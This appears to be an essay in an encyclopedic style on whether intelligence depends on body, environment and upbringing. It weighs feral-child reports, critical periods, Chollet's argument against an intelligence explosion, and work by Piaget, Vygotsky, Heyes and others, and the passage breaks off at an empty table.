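# Whether intelligence depends on body, environment and upbringing, and what feral children show about it

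## The question and the terms needed to follow it

Psychologists, philosophers and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers disagree about how far intelligence depends on things outside the brain: the body, its surroundings, and the people who raise a child. Most of their disagreement comes up in the imagined case of a child who is born with a brain that is excellent by any standard, and who grows up with food and shelter but without people. Would that child become intelligent?

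In 2017 François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued that mind, senses, body and surroundings develop together, so nobody could raise intelligence merely by tuning a brain. He cited as evidence feral children, who are reported to have lived for years in the wild without human company. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, and others replied that a general learner, a system that can learn to do well in a wide range of environments, needs some experience but no particular body or upbringing. The disagreement is partly about facts, but much of it comes from the words "intelligence" and "depends", each of which has several meanings.

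### What intelligence might depend on, and how

People often treat three different claims as one. The first is that intelligence needs embodiment, meaning a body whose senses and movements link the agent to a physical world. The second is that it needs a rich environment, one varied enough to provide something to learn. The third is that it needs a human upbringing, which includes the care, language, teaching and example that other people give a child.

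Different cases bear on different claims. A feral child has an ordinary body and, in a forest, surroundings at least as varied as most nurseries, but lacks an upbringing. An isolated child, kept alive but shut away from nearly all contact, speech and play, lacks both an upbringing and most of the environment. A child born without limbs into an attentive family has both, but has an unusual body. So even a well-attested report about a feral child cannot by itself show that intelligence needs a body.

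"Needs" is just as imprecise. Intelligence might need something in order to develop, or in order to operate once developed, or it might be partly made of that thing. *Embodied Cognition*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example of help in operating. Martin and Schwartz found in 2005 that children worked out a quarter of eight more successfully when they could move pie pieces than when they could only look at them. On the ordinary reading, the pieces are a tool and the thinking happens in the child's head. Defenders of extended cognition count the pieces as part of a larger thinking system.

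| | Needed to develop | Needed to operate | Part of what intelligence is made of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body | A baby who could never move or touch would not learn to think | An adult who lost all movement would stop thinking well | Moving the head to judge distance is a piece of the seeing itself |
| Environment | A child in a bare, dark room would not learn to reason | A child divides eight into quarters better with pieces to move | The pieces are a piece of the reasoning |
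| Upbringing | A child to whom nobody spoke would not learn to reason | An adult needs company, or the words and numbers that others taught, to go on reasoning | Those words and numbers are a piece of the reasoning |

Each cell is a separate claim, and someone can accept one and deny the others. Philosophers have argued longest over the right-hand column. Clark (2008), in *Pressing the Flesh*, reports the philosopher Ned Block's complaint that much work on embodiment mistakes a cause of thinking for a constituent of it. The head-movement example comes from another philosopher, Lawrence Shapiro. People move their heads to judge distance, because nearer objects then appear to shift more, and Shapiro holds that such movements are as much a part of vision as anything the brain computes. Clark's strict criterion for the strongest cases is that one cannot even imagine the experience staying the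 same while the relevant details of the body change. He also concedes that the line between cause and constituent is open to dispute. He sets aside some claims about the body's importance as too obvious to argue over, such as the claim that knowing how to row involves knowing what to do with one's arms and legs.

Evidence from deprived childhoods applies to the left-hand column. If a child who grew up alone cannot reason, something the child lacked may have been necessary for reasoning to develop. It would not show whether an adult who had a normal childhood could go on thinking without a body, let alone what thinking consists of.

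### Skill and the ability to acquire it

"Intelligence" can mean what someone can do now or how well they can learn to do new things. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, traces both ideas through the history of AI and links them to the psychologist Raymond Cattell's distinction between crystallized intelligence (accumulated knowledge and skill) and fluid intelligence (the capacity to deal with unfamiliar problems). Chollet favors the second meaning because skill depends heavily on experience and on priors, which are the assumptions a learner has before it sees any data. With enough of either, an engineer can give a machine almost any level of skill at a given task, but that skill is little evidence of how the machine would handle a different one. The view that intelligence is the ability to learn is older than AI. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) quotes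 the psychologist H. Woodrow, who called intelligence "the capacity to acquire capacity", and notes that adults tend to call a child gifted for learning fast, not for knowing a lot.

Chollet accepts that, in people, skill is usually good evidence of ability. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have had the ability to learn it. A lack of skill is much weaker evidence of a lack of ability. A person who cannot play chess may never have seen a board, and a child who cannot count may never have heard a number.

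A person can lack a basic skill and still be able to reason. *Experience and Brain Development* (Greenough, Black and Wallace, 1987) describes patients born with cataracts who gained their sight through surgery. For at least two weeks, they could tell a square from a triangle only by counting the corners. They couldn't recognise a shape at a glance, as any sighted toddler can, but they could count, remember how many corners each shape had and draw the conclusion. Similarly, a child who leaves a locked room at the age of seven might have no words, numbers or idea of what a picture is, yet learn them at a fair pace once somebody taught her. She might also learn slowly, because the same deprivation can damage the ability to learn. Her test results on the day of rescue would look much alike in either case, so her progress over the following years of teaching is far better evidence of how well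 she can learn.

Defining intelligence as learning ability also has a problem, because any test of learning has to use some particular material. Chollet's test for machines consists of abstract puzzles, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that it may measure aptitude for that kind of puzzle rather than general intelligence. A rescued child might likewise learn to use tools quickly but learn grammar slowly.

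Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) raise a more radical objection in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They argue that nobody can rank minds on a single scale from less to more intelligent. They take general intelligence to be the ability to use information to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. Measuring it with one number would require choosing which goals and environments to include and how much each counts, and equally plausible choices would produce different rankings. They add that accumulated skill and flexible reasoning are so different that any weighting of one against the other would be arbitrary. This objection creates a difficulty for both sides of the debate about feral children. A child from the forest might find food where a schoolchild would starve, yet fail to follow a simple story, and a careful observer could only list such abilities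 and failures, not say how intelligent the child is overall.

Some measurement is still useful despite this objection. Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow that in humans, performance on intelligence-test puzzles perhaps correlates with a broader set of capacities. But psychologists established such correlations mostly among people with ordinary childhoods, so it would be risky to assume that they hold for a child whose upbringing was nothing like that.

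### Early experience and its timing

Whether a deprived child can catch up depends partly on age. Knudsen (2004), in *Sensitive Periods in the Development of the Brain and Behavior*, defines a sensitive period as a limited stretch of development in which experience has an unusually strong effect on the brain. For example, a young barn owl learns to match differences in sound to places around it. If experimenters distort its hearing or vision during this period, the owl learns the wrong matches, but it can still learn the normal ones as an adult if its hearing and vision are normal again and its environment is rich enough.

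A critical period is a sensitive period after which an ability can no longer develop normally. If one of a kitten's eyes stays shut for the first months of life, the open eye takes over most of the connections in a layer of the visual cortex, and opening the shut eye later does not restore the normal pattern.

In their review *A Critical Look at Critical Periods*, Gorzek and Trachtenberg (2025) define a critical period by this permanence alone and reject the common belief that such periods also have a distinct opening. They say language involves both kinds of period. Adults can learn a new language, but people who did not hear certain speech sounds early enough permanently lose the ability to tell them apart. Even permanence may be a matter of degree. *Amblyopia in 2026*, a review of the weak sight that follows abnormal visual experience in early life, favours a graded decline in the brain's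 flexibility over a window that is either open or shut. According to Knudsen, the periods for basic processing also end before those for more complex abilities. Whether rescuers found a child "too late" therefore depends on the ability in question.

Greenough and his co-authors proposed an explanation for why brains are so vulnerable. They described "experience-expectant" development, in which the brain relies on input that every normal environment of the species supplies. The brain grows more connections than it needs, and experience then determines which survive. When a kitten opens its eyes, somewhat less than half of the cells in its primary visual cortex respond selectively to the direction of a line or movement. After several weeks in normal light, nearly all of them respond to particular orientations, but in a kitten that sees no patterns, the selectivity fades. Greenough and colleagues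 contrast this with experience-dependent learning, which stores information that differs between individuals, such as a vocabulary or the location of food. This kind of learning seems to work by forming new connections as needed.

This gives the claim about upbringing a possible mechanism. Knudsen lists early exposure to language and early contact with a caregiver among the experiences a person must have within a certain period to develop normally. If he is right, a human brain needs at least some upbringing to develop normally. It does not follow that intelligence as such needs one. Greenough and colleagues suggest that this reliance on experience evolved because, where the environment is sure to supply the details, genes need to specify the wiring only roughly, and the finished system performs better as a result. A brain of some other design might not rely on experience in the same way.

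### Test scores and confounds

Many reports on deprived children give a mental age, the age at which an average child gets the same test score. A ten-year-old who does as well as the average six-year-old has a mental age of six. An intelligence quotient, or IQ, relates the score to the child's real age, so that 100 is the average for that age. Older tests divided mental age by real age and multiplied by 100, which gives this ten-year-old an IQ of 60. Modern tests compare the child directly with others of the same age.

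If the child then gains four years of mental age in two years of schooling, the mental age at twelve is ten, and the IQ on the old formula is 83. The first score alone suggested a slow child, yet over those two years the child advanced at twice the average rate. A single IQ score can therefore be a poor guide to how fast a deprived child can learn, because the test is designed for children who have met ordinary words and pictures and are used to answering a stranger's questions.

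The other persistent difficulty is the confound, a second possible cause present in the same cases, so nobody can be sure the first caused the effect. If parents abandoned a boy in the woods because he was already disabled, and he cannot speak when hunters find him years later, the cause may be either the isolation or the disability. Hunger and violence can confound a case in the same way.

### The experiment that nobody can run

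The oldest account of a child deliberately raised without speech is in Herodotus's *Histories* (fifth century BC; Godley's 1920 translation). The Egyptian king Psammetichus wanted to know which people was the oldest, so he gave two newborn children to a shepherd, who was to keep them in a lonely hut, bring goats to give them milk, and let no one speak in their hearing. After two years both children ran to the shepherd with outstretched hands, calling "Bekos!" The king learned that this was the Phrygian word for bread, and the Egyptians conceded that the Phrygians were the older people.

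Herodotus heard the story from priests at Memphis, and he dismissed as foolish a Greek version in which the king gave the children to women whose tongues he had cut out. Even if some such experiment took place, the children may have been imitating the goats that were their regular company, since "bek" sounds like a bleat. Chroniclers told similar stories about the emperor Frederick II and James IV of Scotland, but historians doubt them. The Mughal emperor Akbar's trial is better attested. He placed infants with mute nurses and, when he visited in 1582, about four years later, heard no speech from them.

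These rulers were asking about language, but the same design could test intelligence. Researchers would randomly assign a large number of healthy newborns to grow up with or without human company, keep food and medical care equal, and vary the richness of the surroundings separately. They would then teach all the children for years and record how fast they learned. The literary scholar Roger Shattuck called an experiment of this kind "forbidden", and the idea of a critical period explains why. If such a period exists for the ability in question, the harm to the children would be permanent, and the experimenters could find that out only by running the experiment. Researchers have therefore had to study children deprived by accident, cruelty or poverty. These children nearly always lacked several things at once, and no one had examined them beforehand.

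## The case that intelligence belongs to brain, body and surroundings together

Chollet wrote "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" (2017) to refute a forecast about AI. In this forecast, engineers will one day build a machine slightly better than people at solving problems in general. That machine will design a better one, and so on, until human intelligence is soon far behind. Chollet thought the forecasters mistook intelligence for a quantity inside a brain that someone could increase at will, whatever the brain's situation. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

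### The argument of the 2017 essay

Chollet's reasoning comes down to five premises:

1. Every known intelligent system is specialised. A Go program plays Go, an octopus is good at being an octopus, and a human is good at being human.
2. A brain comes prepared for a particular kind of body. A human brain in an octopus's body would probably fail.
3. Children who grow up outside human culture do not develop human intelligence.
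4. Most human problem-solving ability lies outside the brain, in books, mathematics, computers, science and the rest of civilisation.
5. When several parts produce a result together, improving one of them soon stops helping, because the other parts hold it back.

Chollet concludes that intelligence can grow only if mind, senses, body and environment develop together, so nobody can raise it indefinitely by improving a brain alone. He draws this conclusion right after the third premise and argues for the fourth and fifth later in the essay.

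Chollet supports the first premise with examples and the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no problem-solving method beats random guessing on average over all possible problems. He supports the second with a thought experiment in which someone puts a newly made human brain into an octopus at the bottom of the ocean. He doubts that it would ever learn to use eight limbs or survive more than a few days, because a human brain has built-in expectations about its body: hands that grab, a mouth that sucks, and eyes that a reflex keeps on their target as the head moves. A baby needs these expectations to begin controlling its body, and in an octopus they would all be wrong.

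He is probably right that the brain would struggle, but the imagined failure is hard to interpret, because a brain that starved within a week would have had no time to show whether it could reason. At most, the case suggests that a human brain needs a roughly human body to get started. It leaves open whether a brain with other expectations, or none, could learn to use an octopus's body.

The fourth premise has better support. Chollet describes a gifted person of 10,000 years ago, who probably spoke one language of fewer than 5,000 words, never learned to read and met few intellectual challenges. Human brains have presumably changed little since then, yet people can now solve problems this person could not have understood. Chollet infers that surroundings, not brains, limit people today. He adds that if brains were the limit, people with extremely high IQs would have extraordinary power over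 their circumstances, and he thinks they plainly don't.

### What the factory comparison assumes

Chollet compares improving a brain to speeding up the conveyor belt in a factory. Suppose the belt can carry 100 items an hour past three workers, who can handle 60, 40 and 50. The factory produces 40 items an hour, and would still produce 40 if the owner doubled the belt's speed. To produce more, the owner has to help the slowest worker, and then the next slowest.

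The comparison works only if the brain, like the belt, has capacity to spare. Chollet defended that assumption in AI Podcast Clips' *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, an excerpt from an interview. He said Einstein became Einstein because a genius met a big problem at the right time, and that Einstein would otherwise have remained a patent clerk. Chollet thinks many people of similar ability are in that position now. This is plausible, but such people are hard to count because their ability goes unrecognised.

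The comparison also needs more support than the fact that brain, body and environment depend on one another. A field needs both length and width to have any area, yet doubling its length alone doubles its area. Brain and surroundings might combine in the same way, in which case a better brain would always help. Chollet prefers the factory because of a general rule about systems. In AI Podcast Clips' *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he accepted that people can speed up any problem-solving process and that systems do improve themselves. But he said that no system exists in isolation, so improving one part turns another into the bottleneck.

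Finally, people use their brains to build tools, found schools and look for better problems, whereas the belt in the factory cannot train or hire workers. A better brain might therefore ease the bottlenecks around it. Chollet's conclusion requires that it could not do this fast enough.

### What the feral children contribute

Chollet admits that the evidence on feral children is scarce, but writes that children who spend their first years in the wild "become effectively animals" and cannot learn to speak or behave as other people do after they return. His example is Saturday Mthiyane, a boy who was found in South Africa at the age of five and had reportedly been raised by monkeys.

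Chollet says intelligence depends on particular senses and ways of moving, a particular environment, a particular upbringing and a particular problem to solve. The feral children are his only direct evidence about upbringing, and his only real case of people with human brains and bodies who failed to become intelligent. His octopus example is imaginary, and his person of 10,000 years ago had parents and a language.

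Chollet makes two claims about feral children. The first is that they come out of the forest without speech or manners, which shows a lack of skill that anyone would expect in an untaught child. The second is that they can never learn either, which is a much stronger claim because it suggests damage to the ability to learn. Chollet needs the stronger claim, partly because his own first premise is that every intelligence is specialised. On that premise, a boy who has learned to live among animals has specialised in doing so and could be called differently intelligent. Only his failure to learn human ways afterwards would show that he had lost something.

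Chollet also writes that a smart human who grew up in the jungle would be "but a hairless ape." This is hard to establish from reports of real feral children, because some of the children may have been disabled from the start.

Most of the case against an intelligence explosion would remain without the third premise, because it rests mainly on the power of tools and culture and on the rule about bottlenecks. Chollet would lose his evidence that a human mind needs an upbringing to develop, unless he could replace it with evidence from children in locked rooms or bad orphanages. Even accurate reports of feral children would support his conclusion less than they seem to. They would show that a child with no upbringing does not become intelligent, but the factory comparison requires that a person with a normal upbringing would gain little from a better brain.

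### Intelligence as a property of an agent in a context

Chollet switches between two ideas: that a brain needs surroundings to become intelligent, and that the surroundings are part of the intelligence. Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, defend the second idea more carefully. They define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks successfully. A disposition is what something would do in the right circumstances, as a fragile glass would break if struck. They argue that this disposition belongs to an "agent-in-context", meaning an agent together with parts of its environment, tools and culture.

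The argument begins with a circuit made of a battery, a wire and a socket. A bulb screwed into the socket lights up. No one or two of the parts could light it alone, so the disposition to light bulbs belongs to the whole circuit.

They then describe three men with Alzheimer's disease, adapting an example by Clark and the philosopher David Chalmers. Otto sets out from his Manhattan hotel for the Metropolitan Museum with no notes. He takes wrong turns but eventually arrives, because the streets form a regular grid. Notto has a notebook and arrives more reliably. Wotto loses his phone while hiking in the woods and cannot find his way back to his car. Otto and Wotto have the same illness and no aids, so Barack and Jaegle credit the difference between them to the street grid and count Manhattan as part of the system that navigates.

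Barack and Jaegle base their formal argument on a rule about dispositions. Philosophers call something a "fink" if it stops a disposition from showing when it otherwise would, such as a device that cuts the current whenever someone connects a wire. Barack and Jaegle argue that nothing can be its own fink. If a thing on its own always fails to show a disposition when it should, then either it never had the disposition or the disposition belongs to some larger system. They hold that every agent, taken alone, fails in this way because it cannot perform its tasks without suitable surroundings.

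Barack and Jaegle consider an obvious objection, which they call profound. A plant is disposed to produce oxygen and needs carbon dioxide to do so, but nobody thinks the carbon dioxide in the air is part of the plant, so it is unclear why the street grid should be part of what is intelligent. They reply that something counts as part of the system only if it is not present across many types of task. Oxygen doesn't count, because Otto needs it to play tennis and do sums as well as to navigate, but the street grid does, because it helps him with navigation in particular.

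This reply would put language outside the intelligent system, which is awkward for anyone interested in upbringing. People use language to navigate, do sums, plan meals and settle quarrels, so by the same rule it looks more like oxygen than like the street grid. Yet Barack and Jaegle name language as part of a human's context. They do not claim that their conditions settle every case.

Another way to avoid the thesis is to describe the ability more precisely. A key has the power to open a certain lock, but the lock doesn't have to be part of the key. Likewise, Otto alone may have the ability to find his way in a city with a regular grid. Barack and Jaegle have some sympathy for this approach, though they also don't object to calling the whole agent-in-context the agent. Some of the dispute is therefore about where to draw the agent's boundary, and both descriptions predict that Otto will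 reach the museum and Wotto will stay lost.

The thesis matters more in practice when people compare minds. Barack and Jaegle imagine Fred, a master maker of stone axes, and George, who pushes buttons in an automated factory in the year 3000. Fred has trained for many years and invented new techniques. George is often inattentive, yet he makes far better tools and would easily beat Fred on a modern aptitude test. Raising both from infancy in George's world might not make the comparison fairer, because Fred owed his success partly to his family's status, his willingness to obey a master for years and his fine control of his hands, and some of these might not help him there. Barack and Jaegle conclude that intelligence is relative to particular tasks and contexts, that no common measure ranks all agents, and that artificial general intelligence in the strict sense is impossible. Chilson and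 Schwitzgebel, who also reject a single ranking, point out that people who talk of intelligence growing exponentially assume one, since they need a single scale on which to place every intelligence.

The thesis does not fully support Chollet's argument. Barack and Jaegle accept that different agents perform differently in the same context, and they recommend that AI researchers improve both agents and contexts. Someone could agree with everything they say and still expect a much better brain to solve many more problems in the present world.

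### How Chollet's position changed

In the AI Podcast Clips interview excerpt about Einstein, Chollet says that intelligence emerges from brain, body and environment together. He says that a person who never meets a good problem has only "potential intelligence", which he identifies with the performance of the brain. So he concedes that this performance can be greater or smaller, though he declines to call it intelligence.

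In 2019, Chollet defined a system's intelligence as its efficiency in acquiring skill across a stated range of tasks, taking account of its priors, its experience and how far the tasks go beyond what it has encountered before. By this definition, if two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same practice on unfamiliar tasks, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. Skill still depends greatly on experience, but a tester has to correct for that experience, so a feral child's ignorance alone doesn't show a lack of intelligence.

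The body also matters less in Chollet's 2019 account than in his 2017 one. In 2017, he counted the reflex that steadies the eyes among the built-in expectations a human brain needs to get started. In 2019, he listed the same reflex among priors too specific to be of interest, except to someone building an artificial human body. His formal model includes a set of possible inputs and a set of possible responses. These could be an animal's senses and movements, but they could equally be the positions and moves of a board game.

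Chollet also changed his view of tools, or at least his emphasis. In his 2017 essay, he placed most human intelligence in civilisation and its products. In his 2019 paper, he treated intelligence as the process that produces a solution, and argued that a program that records an engineer's solution is no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a written proof. By that standard, a library would contain only the results of intelligence. He still allowed that science as an institution could fit common definitions of an intelligent system.

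He still held that intelligence is specialised, but in a milder form. He compared the mind to the body, which evolved for running on the savanna but can also climb Everest and play basketball. Both are adaptable within limits. People are good at finding a short route through a small number of points, for example, but do badly when asked for the longest route. He also softened the 2017 position considerably by writing that there was no reason in principle to treat human efficiency as an upper bound, and that engineers might build systems that generalise better than people.

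In March 2026 Chollet proposed a different limit, in posts that the economics writer Noah Smith quotes on his blog, Noahpinion. He called intelligence a "conversion ratio" with an optimal value, and compared improving it to making a ball rounder, which makes little difference once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere. He thought smart individuals were not quite at the optimum. He said machines would also have greater speed, unlimited working memory and perfect recall, but that people could mostly get these from external tools.

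The 2026 remarks express the same doubt about runaway intelligence as the 2017 argument, but for a different reason. The earlier reason was that surroundings held back a brain with capacity to spare. The 2026 reason is that the human learner is already close to the best possible, which could be just as true of a learner with no body and no childhood. Tools, described in 2017 as most of human intelligence, are now described as advantages "besides intelligence". The quoted posts contain no measurement of how near people are to the optimum, so the claim is a conjecture.

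Smith thinks diminishing returns are possible, but he doubts that groups of people with tools can match machines in science, because people can share only the patterns that somebody can grasp and explain, while a computer can work with much larger ones. Towell argues similarly in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, a post on a personal blog, that notebooks can store any number of facts but the reader can still think about only a few at once. He also argues that human learning is near its best only on the kinds of problem that human evolution tested. This was Chollet's first premise in 2017, and it counts against Chollet's 2026 claim, because a mind specialised in being human could be nearly perfect at that and still have much room for improvement elsewhere.

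## The case that thinking is built from bodily action and human culture

Psychologists and philosophers defended both halves of Chollet's 2017 claim long before he made it. One tradition holds that thinking grows out of bodily action, and another that children learn to think from other people. The two traditions lead to different predictions about a child who can move but has no human company, and about one who has company but cannot move.

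### How an infant learns that things last

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget thought that babies are intelligent in a practical way before they can speak. In *The Construction of Reality in the Child*, Piaget (1955) argues that a newborn has a few patterns of action, such as sucking, looking and grasping, but does not yet experience a world of lasting things that includes itself. It applies these patterns to whatever it meets, which he called assimilation, and adjusts them when they don't work, which he called accommodation. He thought the ideas of object, space, cause and time all come from this process.

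The idea of a permanent object, one that continues to exist when nobody perceives it, develops in steps. In a passage reprinted in New Learning Online's *Piaget's Stages of Child Development*, Piaget describes dangling a watch in front of a baby of about four and a half months. When the baby reaches for it, he covers it with a napkin, and the baby withdraws its hand as though the watch no longer existed. Yet the same baby can pull a napkin off its own face. A few months later, it will lift a cloth off a toy if part of the toy sticks out.

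Towards the end of their first year, babies search for things that are completely hidden, but they make the mistake of looking where they found an object before, even after watching it being hidden somewhere else. Piaget twice hid a toy parrot under the left side of a mattress, and his daughter Jacqueline, aged ten months, found it both times. He then slowly moved it to the right side and hid it there while she watched, but she looked on the left. He concluded that she still tied the parrot to the action that had worked before. Children overcome this mistake in the second year, and by about two they can also work out where an object has gone when they did not see it moved.

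Over the same months, actions shrink into something like thoughts. At six months, Piaget's daughter Lucienne saw from a distance some toy parrots she had often swung. She briefly shook her legs without trying to reach the parrots, as if to note that these were things for swinging. At sixteen months, she wanted a chain inside a matchbox, but the opening was too narrow for her finger. She stopped, stared at the slit, and opened and shut her mouth several times, wider and wider. Then she pulled the box open. Piaget thought she had worked out the solution with her mouth because she did not yet have words for it.

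These observations are good but few, and they came from children whom Piaget and his wife Valentine were raising themselves, according to the Centre Jean Piaget's (2024) summary of *La construction du réel chez l'enfant*. Later experiments also suggest that babies understand earlier than he thought that hidden objects still exist. In 1985, Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung back towards a box. The babies looked longer when the screen seemed to pass through the space where the hidden box stood. Babies of that age do not search for hidden things, but this may be because they have trouble planning a reach. Critics reply that a longer look might show only that the baby noticed something unusual. Even so, it is now hard to maintain that the idea of a lasting object comes entirely from handling things. A weaker version of Piaget's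 claim could still be true, because looking is also an action.

### Perception and concepts as uses of the body

In *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness* (2001), the psychologist Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë explain more exactly how movement could teach a brain about the world. They imagine engineers exploring the wreck of the Titanic with a remote-controlled vessel when a sea monster scrambles the cables. The engineers no longer know which button moves what or which light belongs to which sensor, but they could work it out by pressing buttons and watching how the lights change. A brain is in a similar position, because signals from the eye do not arrive labelled as visual.

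O'Regan and Noë hold that sensory signals are visual because of how they change with movement. When the eyes turn, the image shifts and distorts, and when they blink, it goes blank. Blinking doesn't affect a sound, but turning the head changes the delay between its arrival at one ear and the other. Touch follows different rules again, since a hand can close around a cup, whereas an eye sees it only from one side. On their theory, seeing means exploring the world with a practical grasp of such rules.

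Their best example is a straight line. If the eye moves along a very long line, the line's image stays on the same receptors, so the signal to the brain stays the same. If the eye moves off the line, the signal changes sharply. This would be true even if the optic nerve's fibres were tangled, so a brain that knew nothing about its own wiring could still discover which things are straight, as long as it could move the eye or at least receive signals from an eye that moved.

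The theory therefore supports only part of Chollet's argument. It implies that a perceiver needs some way to act and sense, but gives no reason why the body must be a familiar one. The human brain in Chollet's octopus would face the same problem as the engineers and might solve it the same way, although the engineers have the advantage of already knowing what a camera is.

In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein tested whether kittens need to move themselves to develop normal visual control of movement. They raised pairs of kittens in the dark, except for sessions in which one kitten walked around a drum and pulled the other along in a basket connected by a system of bars, so that both saw much the same things. The walkers learned to guide their movements by sight, but the passengers did not put out their paws when someone lowered them towards a surface. The passengers recovered within days once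 they could move about freely, so self-produced movement was important for normal development, but its absence did no permanent damage here. The passengers may also have learned that their own movements had no effect on what they saw, which would have hindered them more than learning nothing.

Varela, Thompson and Rosch (1991), in *The Embodied Mind*, extended the idea from perception to thinking as a whole. In their view, which they called enaction, a living thing brings forth its own world by acting in it. Sugar, for instance, is food only because some organisms can live on it. Thompson (2012), in *Sensorimotor subjectivity and the enactive approach to experience*, describes mental life as three intertwined bodily activities: keeping oneself alive, sensing and moving, and dealing with others. Enactivists therefore include other people in their account as well as the body. They also go much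 further than Piaget, and someone can believe that babies need to move without agreeing with them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Enactivism*, the original version of the view denies that thinking involves computing or building representations of the world at all.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reached a similar position by building machines. His robots of the 1980s had layers of simple control. One layer kept the robot from bumping into things, another made it wander, and a higher one sent it towards distant places. Each layer linked sensors to motors fairly directly, and none used a complete map, because the robot could look again. In a later comment quoted in *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*, Brooks said that a robot could have partial models of the world, and that critics were wrong to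 think he rejected internal models altogether.

His robots showed that a machine can get around an office with very little internal modelling, but not that abstract thinking has to begin with such movement. Etzioni (1993), in *Intelligence without Robots*, replied that researchers could study complete agents just as well in software environments, such as operating systems and databases. There is now some evidence that thinking need not begin with a body. Spinelli and Martins (2026), in *Embodied GPT-5.1*, let a language model trained on text and images steer a small wheeled robot by choosing when to advance, reverse or turn. The robot reached a toy penguin in four of five trials and knocked it over in two of five. When the penguin slipped out of the camera's view, the model turned the robot towards where it should have been, which is roughly what Piaget tested in one-year-olds. Later in the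 same run, it mistook a more distant penguin for the original. However, there were few trials, and the model had learned from text and images produced by people with bodies.

In 1999, the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou argued that adults' concepts reuse the systems for sensing and moving, so that thinking about a lemon partly re-enacts seeing, smelling and squeezing one. *Grounding Procedural and Declarative Knowledge* connects this idea to research suggesting that the same neural circuits help people to perform an action and to understand someone else's. In 2003, Diane Pecher, René Zeelenberg and Barsalou found that people were quicker to confirm that a blender is loud after a question about another sound than after one about a taste. Switching between senses seemed to take time, even though the task used only words. The usual objection is that sensory activity might accompany a thought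 without being part of it, just as the thought of a lemon can make the mouth water without saliva being part of the concept.

### Thinking learned from other people

Piaget himself did not believe that action was enough to produce conceptual thought. He wrote that a baby's practical intelligence aims at success, whereas conceptual thought aims at truth and is collective, because people who share a language have to follow common rules. He also expected the move from one to the other to be difficult. In experiments by André Rey, children between three and eight repeated the errors of infancy when a problem was new to them. Some thought a stick could pull an object just by lying beside it.

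Lev Vygotsky, a Soviet psychologist of the 1920s and 1930s, held that every higher mental ability appears first between people and only later within the child. For example, a baby reaches for something too far away, and its mother sees the outstretched hand and fetches the thing. The baby was only trying to grasp it, but the mother's response turns the reach into a gesture, and in time the baby points on purpose.

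Vygotsky explained verbal thinking in the same way. Young children often talk to themselves while they play. Vygotsky thought that this speech goes silent and becomes thinking, whereas Piaget had regarded it as immature speech that dies out. When Vygotsky arranged small difficulties for children, such as a missing pencil, they talked to themselves nearly twice as much. One child who could not find a blue pencil decided aloud to use the red one and wet it to make it darker. The child was guiding itself as an adult might have.

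He also criticised mental age because it measures only what a child can do alone. He described two ten-year-olds who both tested at the level of eight. When an adult helped with leading questions, one could solve problems meant for twelve-year-olds, but the other could solve only those meant for nine-year-olds. A test that allows this kind of help would suit a child who has just come out of isolation.

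Michael Tomasello, who has compared children with apes for decades, argues that human knowledge accumulates because children closely copy how others do things, so each generation can start from the last one's improvements. He calls this the ratchet effect. It depends on an ability to share attention and understand what others intend, which appears at around nine months and which he believes evolved in humans. In 2007, Esther Herrmann, Tomasello and colleagues gave the same tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and two-year-old children. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantity and cause, but far better on those about learning from others and communicating. Tomasello supposes that a child who grew up alone on a desert island would think in ways not very different from an ape's. The test results fit that guess, although all the children tested had grown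 up with people.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich draws much of his evidence from adults in unfamiliar environments. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), he retells how the explorers Burke and Wills ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. They ate a local fern, nardoo, without preparing it as the Aboriginal inhabitants did, and wasted away while eating it. Their companion John King survived because the local people took him in. Henrich concludes that human success comes from knowledge that no individual could have invented alone. In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) summarises Henrich's position as making the "collective brain" the unit of adaptive intelligence. However, the story supports a more modest conclusion, since the explorers lacked a skill and nothing suggests that they could not have learned it.

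Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist at Oxford, makes the most radical claim about culture. In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), she argues that people learn from others both what to think and some of the mental tools they think with. She compares these tools to reading. Humans did not evolve to read, but schooling makes reading so automatic that adults cannot look at a word without reading it. Heyes thinks people also learn imitation, language and mind-reading (working out what others believe and want) from others. In her view, babies inherit a friendly temperament, a tendency to attend to faces and voices, and unusually powerful general abilities to learn and to control themselves.

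Imitation is Heyes's clearest case. To copy a facial movement, a baby has to match something it sees with something it can only feel. Heyes says babies learn the match from being copied by adults, looking in mirrors and doing things together with others. Piaget seems to have recorded an example. At eight months, Jacqueline made a noise with her lips and her father copied her. The sound accompanied both the feel of her own lips and the sight of his, and later she could copy such movements without the sound. At eleven months, when he touched his forehead, she touched her eye and felt around before giving up. She did not find her own forehead until after her first birthday. A large study by Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues (2016) also found no sign that newborns imitate, although defenders of newborn imitation dispute its methods.

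Heyes and Henrich therefore expect different things of an isolated child. Henrich thinks that evolution has equipped people to learn from others, so the child should lack knowledge but have the means to acquire it. Heyes thinks that the child should lack many of the means as well. At first, it might learn reasonably well by trial and error but badly from watching people, and this should improve as others copied it and played with it. Her prediction rules out more. If a child from a bare room could copy an unfamiliar facial gesture on its first day out, that would be strong evidence against Heyes's view but would fit Henrich's. A failure would be less decisive, since Henrich could say that an inherited ability needs ordinary company to mature, as a kitten's vision needs light. General damage would also cause a failure, so an investigator should compare what the child learns by watching with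 what it learns alone.

### Causes and parts of thinking

These authors disagree about how thinking depends on body and culture, and about which matters more. Several make more than one kind of claim, so the table gives each author's main claim.

| | What thinking depends on | Kind of dependence |
|---|---|---|
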